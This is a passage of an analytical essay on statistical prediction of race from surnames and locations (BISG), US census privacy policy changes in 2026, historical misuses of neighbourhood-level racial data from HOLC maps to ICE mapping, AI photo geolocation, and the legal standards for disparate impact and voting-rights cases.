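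The comparison with smoking works less well for small areas, because the link between smoking and cancer holds for millions of people and a block table may describe only ten. On some blocks, every adult gave the same answers about race and Hispanic origin, so an exact table reveals each adult's answers without anyone rebuilding a record. Adding noise to the table makes this less certain, but if the block has 100 people, an outsider can still be nearly sure of their answers.

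The North Carolina test is also a poor test of what the noise was meant to do. Most voters belong to the group that their name and block suggest, so average accuracy depends mostly on them. The main danger in the 2010 tables was to people outside their block's largest group. A better test would measure how often someone could identify those people's race with and without the noise. The Bureau's researchers did something closer to this.

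But absolute disclosure risk is difficult to use as a standard for publishing data. In a segregated country, any accurate table of where racial groups live will improve guesses about individuals, so avoiding the risk completely would mean publishing no such tables. Courts and legislatures need these tables to draw electoral districts, and nobody could measure segregation without them. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is hard to control and call for weighing it against the usefulness of the data.

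Some people's race is already public information. The voter files of six Southern states list the self-reported race of about 40 million people. A prediction reveals nothing new about those voters, but it may still expose the race of neighbours who are not registered to vote.

### Whether harm depends on use

Another way to judge a prediction is by what someone does with it. Kenny and colleagues note that a decision-maker who never uses race directly can still discriminate by using an accurate proxy for it. For example, a landlord could run applicants' names and current addresses through BISG and reject anyone with more than a 70% chance of being Black. The rejected applicants would suffer the same harm whether the landlord used noisy tables, exact tables or a stolen census file. A White applicant named Johnson from a mostly Black block would be rejected too, even though the landlord had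 learned nothing true about his race. Most of what is wrong here is discrimination rather than a breach of privacy.

An auditor could calculate the same probabilities for the same applicants, add them up and find that the landlord rejects Black applicants more often. No applicant would lose anything, even though the auditor and the landlord made their guesses in the same way, so the harm to privacy depends partly on how the guesses are used.

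How predictions of race are used matters, but it can't be the only thing that matters. A list of predicted races can outlast its original purpose. An auditor who keeps the list might be hacked or sell it, and the people on it usually wouldn't know it existed or be able to correct it. A finished audit needs only the totals, so keeping the individual probabilities creates a risk for little benefit.

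How an outsider obtains the information also matters for a census agency, because it has promised to keep people's answers secret. If outsiders could recover those answers, people might stop responding truthfully, even if nobody had yet misused the data. Differential privacy is a good test of whether the Bureau has kept its promise, but it can't show whether a landlord, lender or police force should be allowed to predict someone's race.

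### The ban on noise

The Bureau can no longer use this method. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order banning "noise infusion" from its statistical products. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers differential privacy as well as household swapping, the method behind the 2010 tables. Two methods remain. *Coarsening*, which the order makes the preferred method, reduces detail, for example by rounding counts or merging small areas. *Suppression*, a last resort, withholds figures.

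The Bureau's explanation is that noise had made people worry that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Data users had been complaining since before the 2020 tables came out, and Alabama sued in 2021 to keep noise out of the redistricting data. Coarsening is easier to understand than noise, and readers can see from a rounded figure how imprecise it is.

Privacy specialists expect the ban on noise to reduce either detail or confidentiality. One of them, Damien Desfontaines, who also signed the 2021 reply to Kenny and colleagues, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that attackers rebuild records by solving equations, which is much easier when every published figure is exact. To protect confidentiality without noise, the Bureau would have to publish far fewer figures for small groups. APDU, an association of people who use public data,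 warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) that even some counties may be too small. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, about the population of an average census tract.

Coarser tables would protect people who are unusual on their block, because outsiders could no longer use the tables to tell which block those people live on. But they would do little to prevent race predictions, because predictions that combine surnames with tract or even county tables are almost as accurate as those that use block tables. Coarser tables would also greatly hinder people drawing electoral districts.

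### The delayed survey

The order also disrupted the American Community Survey. On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 figures. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, described the delay as a direct result of the ban.

The Bureau released the one-year estimates on 29 October, over a month later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had removed detail. But these estimates mostly cover places with at least 65,000 residents, which are too large to serve as neighbourhoods for predicting race.

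Small-area predictions need the five-year estimates. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027. Those tables may also look much like earlier ones, because the Bureau is phasing in the new methods and does not expect the survey to comply fully until 2029.

### The proposal to drop race from the census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count exists to divide seats in Congress among the states. It says the process should be "colorblind" and calls race an immaterial characteristic. The census has asked about race since 1790, according to ABC News' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026).

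The same proposal would exclude many noncitizens from the count used to divide the seats. It would also write the limits on questions into federal regulations, whereas earlier administrations left such matters to Bureau policy, as Hands Off Our Census points out in its critical analysis, *The proposal* (2026). A later administration would probably need a new rule to restore the questions.

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 2 November. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028, according to Hands Off Our Census, so the form could still change after the Bureau settles the rule.

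Some arguments for these changes concern identifying individuals. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families quotes the Center for Renewing America, which the White House budget director founded, as saying that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. Georgetown takes this as a sign that one aim of the ban is to help identify noncitizens.

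The same organisation has proposed publishing "corrected" 2020 results without the noise. The June order applies only to new products, so it does not require this. If the Bureau published exact tables in the same detail, it would remove the protection it gave to people who had already answered, and attackers could try to rebuild their records as the Bureau's researchers did for 2010.

### What happens to predictions based on 2020 tables

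None of these changes has affected the 2020 tables so far. They remain public with their original noise, and analysts can still use them with BISG. Their main weakness is their age. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, analysts will still be using the 2020 block tables in the mid-2030s, when new ones would normally have replaced them.

BISG would also lose its source of new surname tables, which come from the same census forms. The loss would matter less at first because the racial mix of most surnames changes slowly, though it would matter more for names that have become common through recent immigration.

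The American Community Survey would then be the main source of new figures. The proposed rule covers questionnaires used to count the population, so the survey could apparently continue to ask about race. But it publishes no tables for individual blocks, and coarsening may remove some of the detail it publishes for larger areas. Voter files from the Southern states would still link names to race, but only for people who register there.

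The extra errors would fall mainly on people who have moved since 2020. A Black family that moves into a formerly White area would be more likely to be mislabelled. The error would hide their race from a landlord using BISG, but also from an auditor trying to detect discrimination against them.

### From a photograph to a neighbourhood

All these methods need an address, which a person can choose to withhold. But AI models can sometimes infer a location from a photograph, even when the file contains no coordinates. They use clues such as vegetation, road markings, architecture and the language on signs.

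In *PIGEON* (2023), Haas, Skreta and colleagues trained a model to work out where photographs were taken and tested it on about 3,000 ordinary photographs from the website Flickr. It placed 37% of them within 25 kilometres of the right spot and 11% within one kilometre. General-purpose chatbots have since become good at this without special training. In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), the investigative group Bellingcat gave 20 models the same 25 travel photographs, and three OpenAI models did slightly better than Google Lens, an image-search tool. Twenty-five photographs are too few to rank the models precisely. The models of late 2026 are probably more accurate than any in these tests.

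Accuracy depends on what the photograph shows. A famous building or a legible shop sign may identify the exact street, while a plain wall or a beach may not even reveal the country. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk from any one photograph.

An error of 25 kilometres, though small on a world map, is far too large for predicting race. A circle of that radius around the centre of Chicago includes both mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods, so an outsider learns little more from it than the racial make-up of the whole city. Even a circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres, which may include several census tracts in a dense area.

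In the ten-block town, uncertainty about where a resident lives removes much of what the census table would add. Someone who knows only that a resident lives in the town would give them a 24% chance of being Black. Knowing that the resident lives on one of the mostly Black blocks raises this to 80%. Suppose a model identifies such a block from a photograph taken at the resident's home, and is right 60% of the time. If its wrong answers give no information about where in the town the resident lives, the chance of their being Black is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 24%, or about 58%.

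This calculation also assumes that the photograph shows where the person lives. Many pictures are taken on holiday, at work or at a friend's house, and the racial make-up of those places is poor evidence of the photographer's race. If the picture shows the person's face, an onlooker will usually form an impression of their race without census data. The neighbourhood adds the most information when someone anonymously posts a picture taken at home, such as the view from a bedroom window.

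Revealing that person's location usually harms their privacy more than predicting their race. A stranger who finds the right house can watch or visit it, and may find the resident's name in property records or a voter file. The name and address together then predict race much better than the photograph did. Adding noise to the census tables would not have prevented this, because the location came from the photograph.

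## How data on where racial groups live have been misused

Someone can harm a racial group without knowing anyone's name or predicting anyone's race. Suppose a landlord in the ten-block town hides an advertisement for a flat from everyone on the two mostly Black blocks. This would hide it from 160 of the town's 240 Black residents (67%) but only 40 of its 760 White residents (5%).

The landlord denies the flat to the block's 160 Black residents, whose race the landlord guessed correctly, and to its 40 White residents, whom the landlord wrongly assumed were Black. More accurate data would reduce the harm to White residents but increase the harm to Black residents, because the landlord could also identify and exclude the 80 who live in other blocks.

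The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, in *Discussion* (2006), use the term *meso data* for tables covering areas small enough to help someone find and target a vulnerable group. Meso data fall between macro data, which are counts for countries or large regions, and micro data, which are records of individuals. Confidentiality law has traditionally protected only micro data, although meso data have often played a part in serious human rights abuses.

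### Lending maps of the 1930s

The best-known American example is the set of maps on which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) graded neighbourhoods from A to D. The federal government created the HOLC in 1933 to refinance troubled mortgages during the Depression. Its staff later mapped more than 200 cities with the help of local estate agents. The forms they filled in included a question about the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families.

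Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, compared the maps of nine of the ten largest cities with census records. More than 95% of Black homeowners lived in the D zones, coloured red on the maps, but 92% of the homeowners in those zones were White. Using the red zones to predict which homeowners were Black would therefore have given a recall above 95% and a precision of at most 8%. A lender who refused everyone in the red zones would still have excluded nearly all Black homeowners, along with a much larger number of White ones.

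These figures don't show why Black families ended up in the lowest grade. Within the D zones, Black neighbourhoods were worse off than White ones, but they should have been better off if the mapmakers had marked areas down only because Black people lived there. The researchers also looked for Black households clustered just inside the D borders, where the mapmakers might have bent a line to include them, and recalculated the totals as if those households had been graded C. They concluded that bias in drawing the maps explains between 4% and 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones.

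This figure is low because discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing had already confined most Black families to poor areas, which would have received a D anyway. The researchers say racism was nonetheless common among the mapmakers.

The HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before the mapping began in 1935. This counts against the usual account that the maps steered loans away from Black neighbourhoods, at least for the agency's own lending. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro and found that the HOLC lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers.

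The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages made by private lenders, behaved very differently. It largely excluded the neighbourhoods where most Black residents lived, both before and after the HOLC drew its maps. Its intent is clear from its underwriting manuals, which advised against insuring loans in areas that were racially mixed or might become so. To judge neighbourhoods, it used block-level data that relief programmes and the census had collected. By the end of 1935, the relief programmes had produced such data for more than 150 cities.

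The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a summary of the same research, reports that only 25 Black households in Baltimore received FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, while the HOLC made hundreds of loans to Black borrowers there. Many of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, an upscale Black neighbourhood whose deeds barred White occupants. The FHA apparently accepted some prosperous Black areas if they were new and unlikely to become mixed.

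Economists still disagree about whether the HOLC maps did lasting damage of their own. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' borders. They found that a lower grade reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades and increased segregation. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues object that the borders followed existing differences. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were 9% lower just inside a D zone than just across the border in a C zone.

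That objection does not refute a second test by Aaronson and colleagues. The HOLC mapped only cities above a certain population, so they compared cities just above and just below the cutoff, and the results were broadly similar to those of the first test. But the maps could do damage only if people used them, and the HOLC tried to restrict them to a few government officials. The evidence against the FHA is firmer, because it comes from the agency's own manuals and from records of the loans it insured.

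### The removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the US government forced people of Japanese ancestry to leave the West Coast and held about 120,000 people in camps. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Census Bureau officials had begun compiling information on where Japanese Americans lived, according to LAist. President Roosevelt signed the removal order the following February. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the Bureau released block-by-block figures that pointed officials to neighbourhoods in states including California and Arizona.

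At that stage the law still barred the Bureau from disclosing individual answers, though not from releasing tables. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence had asked for access to individual records. The Bureau's director, William Austin, opposed them, and they dropped the request, partly because it might have discouraged people from answering the 1940 census. Austin was pushed out in early 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of taking office. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Bureau share individual records for use in the war. The provision expired in 1947, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

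Officials wanted the tables and the names for different purposes. Anderson and Seltzer quote a February 1942 newspaper report that individual records would help catch people who had evaded removal. In March a senator suggested that the army could check its list of evacuees against the census. But the only known release was of the names of people in the Washington, DC, area, which the Secret Service requested in August 1943 while investigating threats against the president. As far as the surviving records show, the Bureau helped with the removal from the West Coast by supplying tables without names.

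The government justified the removal as a military necessity. Some of its own experts disagreed at the time, including the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, and a naval intelligence officer who had studied the Japanese American community. A federal commission later attributed the decision to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". It is hard to know how much the tables contributed, since the army might have found the same neighbourhoods without them. The Bureau's part is no longer disputed. Its director acknowledged it in 2000, and the National Archives' *World War II Japanese American Incarceration* refers to the Bureau's "complicity".

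The census tables caused harm because they were accurate. A more accurate count of Japanese Americans would have made their removal more efficient, and the people affected had supplied the information themselves.

### Tables of Arab Americans

Sixty years later the Bureau gave US homeland security officials two tables on Arab Americans. The census counts people of Arab origin as White, so the tables relied on a separate question about ancestry. *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007) reports that the first table, from August 2002, listed the cities with more than 1,000 Arab American residents, and that the second, from December 2003, gave figures for ZIP codes, divided by country of origin. The public learned of the tables in July 2004, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained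 documents under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* includes both tables.

Homeland Security said it wanted the figures to decide which airports needed Arabic signs about taking money out of the country. Anderson and Seltzer call this explanation "patently absurd". El-Badry and Swanson ask why the department would then need figures by ZIP code, or for cities without an airport. They add that 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently, according to the 2000 census.

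The Census Bureau replied that it had broken no law, and El-Badry and Swanson agree. The Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, said a junior Homeland Security official could not use its public website and had asked a junior Bureau employee for help. Anyone who knew how to use the site could have produced the same tables. The deputy director, Hermann Habermann, said the Bureau worried about how others would use its information but had no authority to choose who received it, according to Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*.

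It is not known what Homeland Security did with the tables. There is good reason for suspicion, but no one has measured any harm to the people counted. El-Badry and Swanson predicted that the affair would make people less willing to answer surveys. Within months the Bureau said it would stop preparing tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations for police and intelligence agencies, though officials could still use whatever was on the public website.

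Habermann later defended the Bureau's position in an article on both episodes. He argued that governments use statistics to share out burdens and benefits, so some people always lose. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for decisions such as dividing public money. But they argue that using a table to find members of an ethnic group turns a statistical system into a surveillance system, and that treating everyone in the group as potentially disloyal is wrong both statistically and ethically. Their argument is stronger, because a town's population is relevant to how much road money it should receive, but a count of Arab residents is no evidence that any of them has done something wrong.

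### Housing advertisements and local prices

In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of letting advertisers discriminate. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* describes a map tool that allowed an advertiser to draw a red line around an area and hide a housing advertisement from everyone who lived there. Advertisers could also exclude people based on interests such as "Hispanic Culture".

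HUD's second allegation was about how Facebook's software chose which members of an advertiser's selected audience would see an advertisement. The software based this choice on how likely each person was to respond. HUD alleged that it used close proxies for protected characteristics such as race, including where people went during the day, and that it used similar proxies to set the price of showing an advertisement to each person. An advertiser who wanted to reach everyone could therefore end up with a racially skewed audience without knowing it.

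Facebook said it was surprised by the charge because it had been working with HUD and had taken "significant steps to prevent ad discrimination", RISMedia reports. Earlier that month, it had announced it would remove ZIP code, age and gender as targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, wrote that such advertisements "should never be used to exclude or harm people", according to Fortune (2019).

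The case ended in a settlement in June 2022. The Justice Department alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had deliberately sorted users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms treated groups unequally in practice. Meta agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements, to change how it delivered those advertisements, and to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. The department announced the settlement on the day it filed the suit, so the allegations never went to trial.

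The map tool's existence is well documented, but the number of people who missed a home because of it is not. HUD wrote that some housing advertisements went to audiences of tens of thousands that were nearly all men or nearly all women, but it gave no such figure for race.

Meta's remedy depends on predicting race. Its new system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser made eligible, by sex and by "estimated race/ethnicity", according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. A court had oversight of the company's compliance until 27 June 2026. This comparison cannot detect when an advertiser has excluded a mostly Black area from the eligible audience, because the area's residents are missing from both groups. Limits on what advertisers can select are therefore also needed.

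Prices can also differ between racial groups when a company sets them by area, even if it never considers race. In the North Carolina data that Xin and colleagues used, listed car insurance premiums were higher on average for Black voters than for White voters, even after adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions. The prices alone don't show intent, because the remaining gap could come from higher local accident or theft costs or from discrimination. A White driver in a mostly Black ZIP code is quoted the same high price as a Black neighbour of the same age and sex.

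### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, has used a map to choose where to operate. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, describes an app made by the software company Palantir. The app marks possible deportation targets on a map and provides a file on each person, with a confidence score for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

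Much of this account rests on sworn testimony. According to a hearing transcript reported by 404 Media, an ICE officer identified as JB testified in Oregon in December 2025 that the app was like Google Maps and that officers used it to see how concentrated such people were in a place. ICE agents had used it during an operation in Woodburn that October. JB's team also had daily arrest targets, according to Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit*.

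The non-profit Innovation Law Lab brought the lawsuit, which alleged that ICE was detaining people without warrants or probable cause. The judge ruled for the plaintiffs and broadly halted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, believes the use of health department addresses confirms its earlier warnings about government data.

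None of this testimony shows that the app contains anyone's race or uses census tables of racial groups. The app starts from records of individuals whom ICE might deport, whereas the tables of 1942 counted everyone of Japanese ancestry. This difference matters less to people who live nearby, because once officers choose a neighbourhood for its density of targets, any resident is more likely to be stopped, including citizens who resemble the people ICE is looking for.

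Sundaram (2026), in *Nearly 40K and counting*, analysed records of more than 37,000 ICE arrests in New York and New Jersey during roughly the first 18 months of President Trump's second term. Most were of Latin American men without criminal histories. The arrests were concentrated in big cities and in small towns with federal offices, prisons or large Latino communities. L.A. TACO's *Data Shows City of L.A. as Extreme Hotspot for ICE Arrests* (2026) breaks down nearly 4,000 arrests in Los Angeles County by city and neighbourhood.

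These patterns do not establish that ICE selected places because Latinos lived there. An arrest at a prison or federal office is weak evidence about the surrounding neighbourhood, and an agency looking for people without legal status would probably make many arrests in Latino areas even if it ignored ethnicity. The evidence of such selection would be much stronger if, among places with similar numbers of deportable residents, arrests were more common where the Latino share was higher.

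The effects reach beyond the people arrested. *74% of U.S. Latinos Say They’ve Seen or Heard About ICE Activity* (Copeland, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly three-quarters of Latinos said they had seen or heard of ICE arrests or raids in their local area in the past six months. The figure measures awareness, so one widely reported raid could account for many of the answers.

ICE's app can do harm whether the address it gives is right or out of date. Officers may find someone using details the person gave to get medical care, or they may follow an old address to the home of people who have nothing to do with the case. One agent admitted in court that the apps sometimes give inaccurate information, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy*.

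### Surveillance cameras in ten cities

Earlier research has found more arrests and a heavier police presence in areas with more Black residents, so one might expect more surveillance cameras there too. Dahir, Sheng and colleagues tested this in *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities* (2025), using Street View images of ten densely populated cities. A computer-vision model searched the images for cameras on buildings, poles and streetlights, and people checked its detections.

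Cameras were most common in neighbourhoods that were about 25% Black or about 50% White, and less common where either group made up nearly all residents. They became steadily more common as racial diversity increased, even after the researchers adjusted for crime. Diversity was more strongly related to cameras than crime was. At the same crime rate, neighbourhoods with a larger Black share had fewer cameras.

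This seems to contradict an earlier study of the same cities, but both results can be true. *Surveilling Surveillance* (Sheng, Yao and Goel, 2021) reported that cameras were concentrated in areas with more non-White residents, and a neighbourhood that is half White has more non-White residents than one that is 90% White. But a reader of the earlier summary could easily assume, wrongly, that cameras are most common in mostly Black areas.

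Dahir and colleagues also followed neighbourhoods over time and found that the number of cameras grew most where White residents moved into mostly non-White areas. They suggest that White newcomers use cameras to watch and control their neighbours, which is possible, but they did not observe who installed the cameras or asked for them. New shops and blocks of flats, which often arrive with wealthier residents, also bring cameras. The study leaves out doorbell cameras, which Street View seldom shows, so it may miss much of the surveillance on residential streets.

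### Photographs of poorer homes

Image models may also misjudge places because of who lives there. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) tested several models on photographs of homes without people in them. One set had about 1,200 pictures of rooms such as kitchens and bathrooms, taken by families in 54 countries with monthly incomes from $27 to $14,753. The table shows how GPT-4V, an OpenAI model released in 2023, described the rooms, grouped by each country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

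| Country's level of development | Correct | Vague, such as "room" | Potentially offensive, such as "slum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |

A family's income explained the differences in accuracy better than its country's level of development, which no longer had a statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for income. Older image-recognition networks did worse than GPT-4V. For 27% of the photographs, their five best guesses included a label such as "slum", "jail cell" or "junkyard". The researchers found similar patterns within the United States, using Airbnb photographs.

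Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and results from photographs of kitchens may not apply to street scenes. But the researchers note that home valuation already uses information from such images. If a valuation model mistook a sound but modest house for a ruin, the owner could be offered a smaller loan or a lower price. In a city where Black families are more often poor, these errors would affect them more often, even though the model never estimated anyone's race.

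## Deciding whether a use is lawful and justified

No general US federal law forbids companies from estimating a customer's race from their name and address. Federal law mainly restricts how companies use the estimate. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, so a lender may not refuse a loan or charge more for it because of an applicant's predicted race.

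### Lending and disparate impact

It is harder to say whether a lender breaks the law when it ignores race but its rules harm one group more than another. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, unlike *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their race. For example, the place-based lender in the ten-block town treats neighbours of different races identically but approves 78% of White applicants and 60% of Black ones.

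If the law covers disparate impact, a person challenging the lender can use that 18-point gap to show that the rule harms one group more. The lender then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. A lender that shows this can still lose if another rule would meet the need with less harm. If the law covers only disparate treatment, the challenger has to show that the lender chose the rule because of race.

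Federal regulators applied the first approach to all consumer credit for nearly 50 years. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as they legally could. The CFPB (2026) then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA, effective 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

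The dispute is partly about the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains. The old regulation instead cited the law's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an "effects test". The National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group, objects that neither the statute nor the court decisions have changed.

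The group sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May with three other organisations. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis that helps lenders test for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the judges can decide for themselves what ECOA means.

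The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that home lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that the rule does not affect state laws. The rule also does not change mortgage lenders' duty to report race.

The CFPB therefore no longer considers a racial gap found with BISG enough to show that a car lender broke federal law. The gap can still give investigators a reason to look for evidence of disparate treatment, such as emails in which managers chose a rule because it would exclude Black applicants.

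The rule also limits what a lender can do about a gap. Under the old regulation, a lender could set up a special-purpose credit programme to reach a disadvantaged group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, says the change "practically eliminates" this option for commercial lenders. A lender that finds a gap would usually have to change the lending criterion that causes it, and apply the change to everyone.

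### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race. In 2024 guidance known as Circular Letter No. 7, New York's insurance regulator told insurers to check their models for unfair effects. Insurers usually do not know their customers' race, and Xin and colleagues write that several such frameworks explicitly allow insurers to infer it with accepted statistical methods.

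Colorado's draft testing rule, published in 2023 for life insurance, is the more specific of the two. Insurers would predict each applicant's race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that uses first names, then use regression to compare approval rates and prices between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates would trigger further tests to find which data caused it.

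Because the trigger is fixed at five points, an error in the measured gap can change whether an insurer has to investigate. In the North Carolina car insurance data, predicted race overstated the Black–White price gap by 29%. The same error would turn a true gap of 4 points into 5.2 and trigger an investigation. If an insurer's data instead understated the gap by a third, a true gap of 6 points would be measured as 4, and the insurer would not have to investigate. Colorado could reduce the risk of missing a gap like this by requiring insurers to report a range of estimates and to investigate whenever the top of the range reaches five points.

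Both states allow the use of inferred race to test a model, but their rules are meant to prevent insurers from using the same prediction to set a customer's price.

### Voting-rights cases before *Callais*

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids election rules that give members of a racial group less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. Under the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Thornburg v. Gingles*, people challenging an electoral map or voting system first had to prove that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that the White majority voted as a bloc that usually defeated their candidates. If they proved all three, a court then considered the wider circumstances.

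Ballots are secret and most states do not record voters' race, so the second and third points require estimates. BISG's main court test was a case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York. In *Clerveaux v. E. Ramapo Cent. Sch. Dist* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described a district where 92% of public-school pupils were Black or Latino and 98% of private-school pupils were White. Every voter in the district could vote for every seat, and no candidate preferred by minority voters won a contested election from 2008 to 2018.

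The plaintiffs' expert, Matthew Barreto, used BISG to predict the race of each person who had voted. He added up the probabilities in each precinct, then used King's method and a related one to estimate how each group had voted. The school district's expert, John Alford, used American Community Survey figures for citizens of voting age. These figures came from a sample of about 10% of the population, covered areas that didn't match the precincts, and included people who had not voted. Alford found no legally significant racial divide.

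The trial judge checked BISG against the usual standards for expert evidence. She found that others could test the method, that scholars had reviewed its use on precinct data, and that its predictions matched self-reported race 90% to 96% of the time. She did not explicitly decide whether scientists generally accepted it. The appeal court agreed that the BISG analysis was reliable and better than the alternative.

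The 90% to 96% figure overstates BISG's accuracy for minority voters, since later tests found that it mislabelled about a third of Black voters in Southern states. But Barreto needed the racial make-up of precincts, and errors about individuals partly cancel out in a total. The main advantage of his data was that they covered the people who had voted. The law review article *A Novel Method For Showing Racially Polarized Voting* predicted that BISG would be a "critical advancement" because older methods sometimes left plaintiffs unable to prove their case.

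### What *Callais* changed

*Louisiana v. Callais*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 April 2026, made Section 2 claims much harder to win. Louisiana had drawn a second mostly Black congressional district after a judge found that Section 2 probably required one. The Court held, six to three, that Section 2 had not required it, so the state lacked a good enough reason to draw the district by race.

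A state now breaks Section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The Court kept the three *Gingles* conditions but tightened them. Plaintiffs usually offer an alternative map to show that another minority district is possible. They may no longer use race to draw it, and it must meet the state's lawful goals, including political goals such as protecting Republican incumbents, just as well as the state's own map does. When plaintiffs show that racial groups vote differently, they must also show that party does not explain the difference.

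Suppose 90% of Black voters and 30% of White voters choose the Democrat in a general election. If Black and White voters in the same party support the candidate equally often, party explains the whole 60-point difference and the result doesn't support the plaintiffs' case. A Democratic primary in which 80% of Black voters and 20% of White voters choose the same candidate would be much better evidence.

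BISG can still help with that comparison. *Callais* changed what plaintiffs must prove, but the decision did not depend on how anyone estimates race. However, an expert who used BISG to decide where to draw an alternative district would be using race, so the map would have no value as evidence. The expert would have to draw the map first and estimate its racial make-up afterwards. Some versions of BISG also use a voter's party to predict race, as Argyle and Barber's did. An expert who needs to separate race from party should leave party out of the prediction.

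The appeal court in the East Ramapo case held that plaintiffs need not prove racial motives, but that part of its ruling no longer fits the Supreme Court's test. The Supreme Court majority says its test requires only a strong inference of intent, not a finding of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan's dissent calls the new burden "nearly impossible" to meet, because a state can simply say it acted for party advantage. Her objection is strong wherever race and party closely overlap, since the same map will usually serve either aim.

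*Callais* is already affecting pending cases. In Galveston, Texas, a court asked both sides in May to explain how it affected a dispute over local districts. In a reply filed by the Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), the plaintiffs argue that their case is not about a failure to draw new minority districts. State law offers another route. New York's Voting Rights Act remains in effect after the state's highest court rejected a town's challenge in November 2025 (Holtzman Vogel, *New York State Court of Appeals Rejects Challenge to State Voting*). The court held that the town could not bring the challenge, so a different opponent might still try.

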